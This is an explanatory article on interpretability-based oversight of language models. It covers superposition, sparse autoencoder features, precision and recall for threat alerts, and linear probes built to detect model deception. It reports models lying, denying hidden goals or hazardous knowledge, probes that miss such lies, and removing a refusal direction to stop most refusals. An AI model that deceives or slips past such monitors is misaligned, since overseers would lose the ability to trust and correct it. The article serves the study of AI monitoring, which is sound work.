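# When human concepts map onto many model features or none at all

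## How a human concept can match, or fail to match, something inside a model

People who oversee an AI model can read what it writes. They can also inspect the numbers it computes along the way and set rules for acting on what they find, such as "Alert if the model is threatening the user." *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the AI company Anthropic now wants monitors that look inside a model because newer models work out more of their answers without writing the steps down, so someone who reads only the text may miss more.

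The rule works only if some quantity inside the model rises when the model makes a threat and stays low otherwise, and if the rule's author can find that quantity. Neither is guaranteed. People define "threat" to suit their own purposes, so a court, a school and a content moderator would each define it differently, and a language model's training doesn't require it to sort text the way people do. The quantity also has to distinguish the model's own threats from threats in its input. If a user pastes in a blackmail letter and asks for advice, an alarm that responds to any threatening text will go off even though the model has done nothing wrong.

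### Activations, neurons, directions and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The numbers computed for a particular input are the network's activations. Its weights, which are fixed by training, determine how one list leads to the next. A language model computes new activations at every layer for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions, so researchers mostly describe activations geometrically.

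A neuron is a single entry in the list, at a layer where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mostly keeps the word "neuron" for this case. Because the function acts on each entry alone, training somewhat favors lining up meaningful properties with single entries. Without such a function, one could apply an invertible linear transformation to the entries and undo it in the next layer's weights. The model would behave exactly as before, though every entry would mean something else.

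A direction is a weighted sum of activations with fixed weights, say 0.6 times one neuron minus 0.3 times another. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Many researchers suppose that networks represent properties of their input along directions. Under this assumption, two properties with strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂ and directions *W*₁ and *W*₂ produce the activations *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂. One argument for the assumption is that a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can detect any property represented along a direction in a single step. But the assumption does not hold everywhere, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some meaningful properties have a more complicated geometry than one direction.

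A feature here is one entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries at a time. Many papers use the word more loosely, for any property a network represents. "Unit" means a neuron, a direction, a feature, or a group of them that someone proposes as the counterpart of a concept.

### Why concepts share neurons

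A language model benefits from representing far more properties than it has neurons. If every property needed a direction exactly perpendicular to all the others, *d* neurons could represent at most *d* properties. But the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with *d*, so a network can represent many more properties than it has neurons by giving each one such a direction. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It causes interference, because one property's presence produces small false readings along the other directions. Interference stays low when properties are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few then occur together. ReLU can also remove small errors.

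Three properties and two neurons are enough to show this. The properties can be represented by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first property is present, the neurons hold 1 and 0. Reading along that property's direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the network recovers the property without error. When the first and second properties are both present, the neurons hold 0.5 and 0.87, and each of the two properties reads as 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, their contributions cancel and both neurons hold 0, so the network recovers none of them. The first neuron goes up for one property and down for the other two, so no single property accounts for its value.

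Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several concepts that people regard as unrelated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that rare properties are natural candidates for superposition because they seldom occur together. This is a problem for anyone writing a rule about threats, if threats are rare in the model's output. The same work suggests that safety-critical properties may require cleaner directions, but a property that is very important to an overseer can have little effect on the training objective.

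A single neuron can also come to represent several concepts without any superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with one neuron that is either on or off. Each input is one of four equally common kinds of context, and each kind has a different correct next token. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the model predicts that token correctly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two kinds, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because training lowers loss, it favours the neuron that fires on two kinds.

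### Four outcomes

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes concepts and units in the same terms, as sets, so that they can be compared. A concept is the set of examples it applies to, and a unit picks out the set of inputs on which it is active. Comparing the two then means measuring how much these sets overlap.

In the convenient case, one unit fires on all threats and on nothing else. The rule then needs only one condition, and the unit's label is accurate.

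A concept may instead need several features, for one of two reasons. The features may each be too narrow. For example, a model might have one feature for threats of violence, one for blackmail and one for threats to someone's job, so a rule for identifying threats has to join them with "or". Alternatively, the features may each be too broad. If one fires on threats and angry complaints, and another on threats and film dialogue, only threats set off both, so the rule has to join them with "and".

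Zhang and colleagues work out when the "and" strategy can succeed for a common type of sparse autoencoder, in which each feature divides activation space with a flat boundary and fires on one side of it. The conditions depend on the threats' convex hull, the region enclosed by a tight skin stretched around their points in that space. Among a finite set of examples, one feature can separate the threats perfectly only if their hull shares no points with the hull of all the other messages. Separating them with several features together requires only that no other message lies inside the threats' hull. If harmless messages lie inside it, adding more boundaries cannot exclude them without also excluding threats. These results describe what suitable features could do, but training may not produce such features.

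A unit may also respond to several concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. A rule that treated this neuron as a car detector would therefore also flag cats. Olah and colleagues generated images to excite the neuron and saw a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no subtle element common to all of them.

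Cammarata, one of those authors, has since changed position. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offered as a working hypothesis, argues that the field misread its standard examples of polysemantic neurons. In the new reading, the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The same news report records sharp doubts about the essay, including from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considered it little more than a hunch.

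Zhang and colleagues argue that the two readings of the neuron do not conflict. The neuron picks out one set of images, which covers two concepts for someone who has the words "cat" and "car" but only one for someone who has a word for the shape. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise hold that whether a neuron is judged polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept, though they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) notes a similar ambiguity in language, where a neuron that fires on passages about lenders and about riversides may simply be tracking the word "bank".

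A neuron that responds to only one thing is of limited use to someone writing a rule if that thing isn't the concept the rule is meant to cover. A detector of V shapes is still a poor detector of cars, and a rule built on a neuron that responds to the word "kill" would flag advice on how to kill a frozen computer program.

Finally, there may be no unit that matches the concept. This can mean that the model does not distinguish threats from other messages, in which case no search will find one. It can also mean that the model does distinguish them, but no unit on the list isolates the difference. Zhang and colleagues note that when their test finds no feature active on every example of a concept, the dictionary may still hold information about it. A model may also have features that match no human concept. Elhage and colleagues decline to define features as human-understandable properties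 because a network might track something useful that people do not yet understand.

### Precision, recall and F1

Most real cases fall between these outcomes, so it helps to score how well a unit matches a concept. Suppose a model has written 1,000 messages, and people have labelled 100 of them as threats. A feature counts as firing on a message if its activation rises above a chosen threshold anywhere in the message.

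Precision is the share of the messages a feature fires on that are threats. Recall is the share of the threats on which it fires. Bricken and colleagues call the same pair specificity and sensitivity, although statisticians usually mean something else by specificity. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a unit can't score well on precision or recall alone. A feature that fired on all 1,000 messages would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

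Suppose that the dictionary contains three candidate features, A, B and C, and that ten of the threats set off both A and B.

| The rule fires on | Messages flagged | Threats among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| A or B | 80 | 75 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| C | 300 | 90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

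A rule based on A never raises a false alarm, but it misses 60 threats. Anyone who inspects the messages on which A fires will find that all 40 are threats, and may well mistakenly conclude that A is the threat feature. Finding the 60 misses requires starting from the threats and checking whether A fires on each one. A rule based on B misses 55 threats and wrongly flags five harmless messages.

Joining features A and B with "or" works much better than using either alone. The ten threats they share count once, so the rule fires on 40 + 50 − 10 = 80 messages. It misses 25 threats and still wrongly flags only five messages. Joining them with "and" instead misses 90 threats, because each feature was already too narrow.

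C misses only ten threats, but it also fires on 210 angry complaints, such as letters to an airline that customers asked the model to draft. Seven in ten of its alerts are therefore wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. If the message goes to a human reviewer, C could be an adequate first filter. If the rule shuts the conversation down, it cuts off 210 people who were only complaining. F1 can't settle whether C is acceptable, because it gives precision and recall equal weight. An overseer who would rather read 210 complaints than miss another 50 threats will prefer C to A, regardless of their F1 scores.

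The scores also depend on how common threats are in the test set, and one message in ten is a high rate. Suppose the rule "A or B" is used where only one message in 1,000 is a threat, and it flags threats and harmless messages at the same rates as before. Among 100,000 messages, it catches 75 of the 100 threats, so recall is still 0.75, but it also wrongly flags about 555 of the 99,900 harmless messages. Precision drops from 0.94 to 0.12 and F1 from 0.83 to 0.21, even though the model and the rule are unchanged. Raising the threshold would usually reduce false alarms but miss more threats.

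### Which unit fits the concept, and which concept fits the unit

Someone writing a rule starts from a concept and looks for a matching unit, while someone interpreting a model starts from a unit and looks for a matching concept. These two searches can give different answers.

Feature C shows the difference. If its 210 complaints are all the angry complaints in the set, then as descriptions of C, "threat" scores 0.45, "angry complaint" scores 2 × 210 ÷ (300 + 210), or 0.82, and "hostile message", meaning a threat or an angry complaint, scores 0.98. In a smaller dictionary where C was the only feature that responded to threats, a search starting from "threat" would return C as the best available unit, while a search starting from C would return "hostile message". Both results would be correct. The F1 for C and "threat" is 0.45 in both searches, but the first compares C with other units, while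 the second compares "threat" with other concepts.

Zhang and colleagues describe exactly how the two searches are related. The first starts with a concept and finds every unit that is active on all of its examples. The second finds every input on which those units are all active. The result always contains the original concept, but it may contain more. In their illustration, three neurons cover "tiger", and one of the three also covers "car", so a search that started from that neuron alone would return both animals and vehicles. If C were the only feature that fired on all 100 threats, searching from "threat" to features and back would return complaints as well as threats. A concept has an exact match among the available units only when the two searches together return that concept and nothing else.

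Researchers also have to choose which evidence to use when deciding what a unit means. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. For the rule about threats, this could help distinguish a feature that fires on a pasted blackmail letter from one that pushes the model towards making a threat itself.

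Each label in a feature dictionary names the concept that fits a particular unit. Someone writing a rule about threats needs to find the units that fit that concept, and will often search the labels for the word "threat". That search would miss C if its label read "hostile message". It could also miss A if A's forty messages were all threats of violence and its label mentioned only violence.

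## Defining a concept by examples and testing whether the model encodes it

A rule's author who doesn't want to depend on someone else's labels can start from examples. They collect cases that the concept covers and cases it doesn't, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two using only the model's activations. Researchers have tried this many times with deception, and their results depend heavily on the examples they chose.

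### Turning "deception" into labelled examples

Something can cause a false belief without being deceptive in the way that worries an overseer. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) compare a stick insect, whose body fools predators whatever it does, with an opossum that plays dead by instinct and a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent will think. They want to detect behaviour like the poker player's. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be closer to the opossum, but a single transcript isn't enough to tell. We would need to test, for instance, whether the model changes its story when Alice becomes suspicious.

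The examples also need to include near misses, which resemble deception but don't count as it. The most common is honest error. A model that names last year's prime minister because its training data is old has said something false without lying. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reserves "lying" for cases where the model knows the right answer and has an incentive to give a false one. Likewise, under the definition in *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (2024), a person who sincerely argues that the Earth is flat is not deceiving anyone.

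Fiction is harder to classify. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, asks the model to play a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also described its own upright posture and steady voice. Smith and colleagues think this suggests it was writing a story. A prompt may also change what the model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to convince it otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been honest.

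Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid some of these problems by labelling only knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. They attribute a belief to the model if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model states it once pressure to say otherwise is gone, or if the model's training required it. An annotator can label the lie by reading when the evidence is in the conversation, but otherwise the text may not be enough. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues built two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, and the denial is true for one model and a lie for the other.

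Researchers have labeled role-played answers in opposite ways. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even when a prompt has told it to play a flat-earther. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) counts true statements as lies in a dataset where the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, because the user expects false ones. An overseer worried about readers being misinformed would want the first definition.

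Any definition based on belief also leaves out harm done without deceit. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes probes that detect a model hiding a hostile aim but miss one that regards its hostility as right. A rule meant to cover both kinds of model needs a second concept.

### When annotators disagree

Even with a written definition, people apply it differently. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

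κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a person and a language model each labelled the same 50 responses from DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and deceptive replies. They agreed on 86% of the responses, compared with about 50% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.72.

Agreement varies with the subject and with the judge. In *DECOR* (2026), two experts labelled responses to 600 scenarios and reached a kappa of 0.836 overall, but only 0.554 on scenarios about education. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), language models applied one rubric to 600 responses, and kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across pairs of models. It also notes that agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since nobody has a true label for these responses.

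Disagreements between annotators can show what a definition is missing. In *Four Bridges* (2026), three annotators classified an agent's conduct in 24 runs of a game, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71. Most of the disagreement was about whether a dangerous plan had come from the agent or from another player, and whether an act still counted after the agent had disclosed more. The written rule already answered the second question, so the annotators may have needed worked examples more than another rule. Small differences between probe scores mean little until people can agree on such cases.

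### Training a linear probe

Suppose *h* is the list of activations at one layer while the model writes a response. A linear probe gives each activation a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(deceptive | *h*) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

The weights *w* form a direction in activation space, and *b* shifts the point at which the total is 0 and the probability is 0.5. A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts *w* and *b* so that the labelled examples receive probabilities close to their labels, 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest.

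The score has to come from examples held out of training. If a layer has 5,000 activations and the training set has 1,000 examples, some choice of *w* will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Variants of one scenario should also all be in the training set or all be in the test set, or the probe can score well by detecting the scenario rather than the concept.

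The next step is to compare the test score with chance. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples, guessing gets 50% right. If only one in ten is deceptive, a probe that labels every example honest gets 90% right but detects no deception. Many researchers therefore report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Chance is 0.5, a perfect ranking is 1, and a score well below 0.5 means the probe ranks examples backwards. AUROC doesn't depend on how common deception is, so a probe with a good AUROC can still have poor precision where deception is rare.

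### How detection varies with the kind of lie

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether a probe trained on one kind of lie detects others. Their training examples came from DolusChat, which divides its lies into fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. For example, a seller asked about a car that has been in an accident could falsely claim it has a new engine, leave out the accident, or call a decent car flawless. The four test sets came from Liars' Bench, an existing collection of lies told by language models.

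The table gives AUROC scores for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open-weight language model. The first two score columns are for logistic probes, which use the formula above. These probes were trained on 1,000 DolusChat examples and read the response at two depths in the network. The last two columns are for probes that read the activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in.

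| Test set | The lie | Response, 20% depth | Response, 66% depth | Follow-up, trained on DolusChat, 66% depth | Follow-up, trained on the same test set, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | A false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | A wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
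| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The last two columns use the same activations and differ only in training data. For denials of hazardous knowledge, training on half of the test set and testing on the other half raised the score from 0.12 to 0.95. The activations therefore differ between honest and deceptive responses in that set, but a probe trained on DolusChat learned the wrong difference. At a threshold of 0.5, the logistic probe at 66% depth detected 99% of the lies in Convincing Game and none of the denials of hazardous knowledge. A second model, Gemma-2-27B, also gave uneven results, with AUROCs of 0.67, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.35 on the four sets.

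No single kind of training lie worked best. At 20% depth, exaggerations gave the best probe for Convincing Game, fabrications for Harm-Pressure Choice, and omissions for denials of hazardous knowledge. At 66% depth, fabrications were best for Convincing Game and omissions for both harm-pressure sets. For Gender Secret, leaving out DolusChat was best at both depths. Mixing all three kinds of lie was never best. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the size of the gaps in the table is more informative than the exact order.

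They suggest that the scores are near 0.13 because the model represents a fabrication in the opposite way to a denial of dangerous knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned some other property that accompanies lies in DolusChat and honest answers in the test set. They acknowledge that the difference between the two datasets probably contributes.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found a similar gap on ten test sets. A probe trained with a generic instruction to be honest or deceptive had a mean AUROC of 0.689. They then wrote instructions for particular types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Using the best of these for each test set raised the mean to 0.797, although they chose it after seeing the results. Probes trained on part of a test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Natarajan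 and colleagues recommend that organizations decide which type of deception they most need to catch and build a probe for it.

Training on more varied examples may reduce the need for that. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 families of examples. About half contain a falsehood that an annotator can identify without special knowledge of the model. Their best probe also distinguished a true denial of a hidden goal from a false denial with identical wording, with an AUROC of 0.995. But that probe is a small transformer that takes input from many layers and tokens, so the variety of the data may not fully explain the result.

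### Ruling out what goes along with the concept

A probe can use any property that separates the positive examples from the negative ones, so the choice of negatives determines which properties it can use. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. If the negatives are all names of non-politicians, the probe may respond to anything political. If they are random words, it may respond to any person's name.

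For deception, one such property is obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues asked a model questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is true but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but obeys it. They measured how well truth probes and lie detectors from earlier research ranked true answers above false ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one did worse than chance, and one of these had an AUROC of 0.032. The exception had ranked answers backwards in other tests.

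Prompts can skew a probe's results in the same way. One probe scored 0.901 when the false answers came from a model playing a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician and the true ones came from the ordinary assistant. Its score fell to 0.328 when Von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the same role-play prompt, so it had apparently relied on the prompt.

To fix this, they trained a linear probe on simple facts and included cases where the prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, so that obeying the prompt means giving a false answer. The probe scored 0.976 on the role-play test with shared prompts and 1.000 on the square-brackets test. The second score is unsurprising, since they designed the training set around that problem, but the first suggests that the fix carries over to new material. It won't cover everything, though. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, an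 older probe passed all three of their tests for misleading properties almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 on the role-play test.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorizing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this in probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Hewitt and Liang created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared, in both the training and the test data. If "cat" drew the adverb tag, it was tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

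They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the probe with a hidden layer learns random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy mostly reflects its own capacity and is little evidence of whether ELMo represents grammar. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. The linear probe also memorizes a good deal, so using a linear probe doesn't rule out memorization.

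The random labels have to follow some pattern that recurs in the test data. If each example were labeled independently at random, any probe would score at chance on new examples, however much it could memorize. For deception, one might assign each scenario a random label that all its variants share. This control matters most when the same people, topics or scenarios appear in both the training and test data.

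The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends control tasks, and researchers adapt them to their own data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes could have succeeded just by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning an internal state came from, so one control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another.

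*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control tasks do not measure the probe alone, as they are meant to. The model's activations cannot contain the random labels, but they do contain the word each label depends on, so a high control score partly reflects the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which accounts for the effort of learning the labels as well as the final accuracy. No control with random labels would have exposed the obedience problem, because obedience is a real property that the model represents.

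### How many neurons the probe needs

An ordinary linear probe can spread its weights over thousands of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues restricted theirs to *k* neurons and measured how the F1 score on new examples changed with *k*. There are too many possible sets of neurons to try them all, so for larger *k* they first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without a given property. They trained a probe on these, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, retrained, and repeated this from *k* = 256 down to *k* = 1. They tested over 100 properties in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

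If F1 is high at *k* = 1 and barely rises after that, the concept is concentrated in one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found some neurons that were active almost only in French text and others almost only in Go code. If F1 starts low and climbs as *k* grows, the concept is spread across several neurons. For the phrase "social security", they found three neurons that each also responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they tested.

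A rising curve doesn't show why a concept is spread across several units. In the earlier threats example, the best single feature, B, had an F1 of 0.60, and "A or B" had 0.83. The curve would rise because each feature covers only some of the threats, whereas each "social security" neuron covers the whole phrase along with much else. One can check which units fire together to tell these cases apart. If a model recognized athletes through a separate neuron for each sport, usually only one would fire for a given athlete. That check fails when a concept combines several others. A model could identify living female soccer players from three neurons, for being alive, being female and playing soccer, and all three would fire together.

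A high score at *k* = 1 also needs checking. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers. In a wider sample, titles accounted for less than half of its activity, and the rest came from section headings. The test set contained too few headings to show this.

### One direction or several for refusal and truth

A concept can be spread over many neurons and still lie along one direction, because every linear probe reads a single direction no matter how many neurons it uses. Whether one direction is enough is a separate question, which researchers have studied most closely for refusal and truth.

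Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction controls whether a language model refuses a request. They found it by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues repeated the calculation for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests for help with crime, requests too incomplete to answer and requests that assume the model has a body. The resulting directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

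The method alone could produce this much overlap, because ten of the eleven directions start from the same average over harmless prompts. If two kinds of refusal were as far from each other as each is from that average, the three points would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions would have a cosine of 0.5 even if the model had no separate representation of refusal.

The interventions are better evidence that the kinds of refusal share something. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety, so that direction doesn't account for all refusals. But removing one direction calculated from a mixture of all eleven kinds stopped between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals of harmful prompts, depending on the model. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025)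 describes, in every model tested, cones of up to five dimensions in which any direction strengthens refusal. So one direction can control most refusals even though other directions can too.

Truth probes trained on plain statements such as "Paris is in France" often fail on negated ones such as "Paris is not in Spain". Bürger and colleagues, as summarized in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), explain this by proposing that truth occupies a plane in which a second direction represents whether the statement is negated. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, add that the truth direction also changes with the layer, the type and difficulty of the task, and the instructions in the prompt. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives a more optimistic account of how well truth probes transfer to new material, but disputes that every model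 has a consistent truth direction.

Ying and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. Their probes trained on one kind of statement transferred well among definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But they did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on lies told to agree with a user and on the dataset where true statements count as lies. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a general direction existed that training on one kind had not found.

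To count the directions, they then trained a probe on all the data, erased its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each worked on every kind of statement. After erasing the general directions, they found others that worked on one kind and were near chance on the rest. A probe's failure after its direction has been erased is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone unless a newly trained probe fails too, a point *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes in its title.

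These results favour training a single probe on as many kinds of the concept as possible when the goal is to flag the concept in any form. The probe may find a direction that works for all of them, even if the model has many narrower directions.

### What a good probe score establishes

If a probe does well on new examples, beats its control task and still works when tested with misleading properties, someone can read the information out of the model's activations, which may be enough for an alarm.

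A successful probe doesn't show that the model has one natural unit for the concept, because a probe finds a boundary for whatever labels it is given. If someone labeled every threat and every recipe as positive and everything else as negative, a linear probe would probably learn this too, but nobody would conclude that the model has a concept of threats-or-recipes.

A model may encode information without using it. When Ying and colleagues pushed a model's activations along the general truth direction, the model became slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, while most of the narrower directions made it slightly better.

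## Looking for the concept in a dictionary of labelled features

Every new probe needs its own labelled examples, but a sparse autoencoder may make these unnecessary. Researchers train it once on a model's activations and label each of its features, and a rule's author can then search the labels for "threat". How far the author can trust the result depends on the training objective and how carefully someone has checked the labels.

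### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

A sparse autoencoder turns *x*, the list of activations from one layer of a model, into a much longer list of feature activations, most of which are zero. It then uses the longer list to rebuild *x*.

The first part, the encoder, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each feature. An activation function then sets most of these sums to zero. The simplest choice is ReLU, which removes the negative ones. The second part, the decoder, has one direction *d*ᵢ for each feature. It multiplies each direction by that feature's activation *f*ᵢ and adds up the results:

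*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ·(*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ)

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt list, and training adjusts the weights *w*ᵢ, the directions *d*ᵢ and the constants *b* and *c*ᵢ to minimize a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors and the second penalizes feature activity. Suppose an input's activations lie *s* units along one feature's unit-length direction and no other feature is involved. If the feature's activation is *a*, the loss is (*s* − *a*)² + λ*a*, which is smallest when *a* = *s* − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a property of strength *s* = 2 produces an activation of 1.8, and a property weaker than 0.2 produces none. Raising λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse.

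Top-K, another activation function, keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can choose the number of active features directly. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used *k* = 64 with a dictionary of about 512,000 features for a version of ChatGPT-4o. Bricken and colleagues used ReLU on a far smaller model with 512 neurons, and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion lists of activations. In the 4,096-feature dictionary they studied most closely, 168 features did not fire on any of 100 million examples.

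The loss rewards a direction for reducing the total error, not for matching a human concept, so it favours common properties over rare ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Some directions appeared often and others very rarely. Four types of sparse autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth, Top-K, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were the most common ones. Unlike real properties, the artificial ones occurred independently of one another, but Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to be harder still. If threats are rare in the training text, the dictionary may have no feature for them.

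### Writing and scoring the labels

A dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models to label them. Korznikov and colleagues describe a typical method. For each feature, they collect up to 15 passages on which it fires most strongly and ask a language model for a short description. They then collect 100 other passages, 50 on which the feature fires at various strengths and 50 random ones on which it doesn't fire. A second language model predicts from the description alone which of these passages activate the feature. The description's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing scores 0.5.

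In a more detailed test, Bricken and colleagues had the language model Claude predict how strongly a feature would fire on each of 540 tokens, then measured the correlation between its predictions and the true values. Claude did significantly better on features than on neurons. A human annotator who didn't know which were which also rated features as more interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

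A label that is too broad can still score close to 1. Feature A in the earlier example fired on 40 threats of violence and missed 60 other threats. If someone labelled it "threats", the second language model would correctly predict that the feature fires on the 50 activating passages. It would also be right about nearly all of the random passages, because random text seldom contains the threats that the feature misses, such as blackmail letters.

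### A label that fits only the strong activations

One of Bricken and colleagues' features responds to Arabic script, which is used for Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. This label is unusually easy to check because a computer can recognize the script from its character codes. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires.

That 81% is an average over very different cases. When the feature's activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are Arabic script. When the feature is barely active, only 25% are, which is still about 190 times the background rate. Weak activations therefore carry some information, but a rule that treated any activation above zero as Arabic would often be wrong. Looking only at the strongest examples would hide this, so Bricken and colleagues sampled examples evenly across the whole range of activation. They suggest that weak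 activations could be inconsistent because a learned direction lies at a slight angle to the ideal one.

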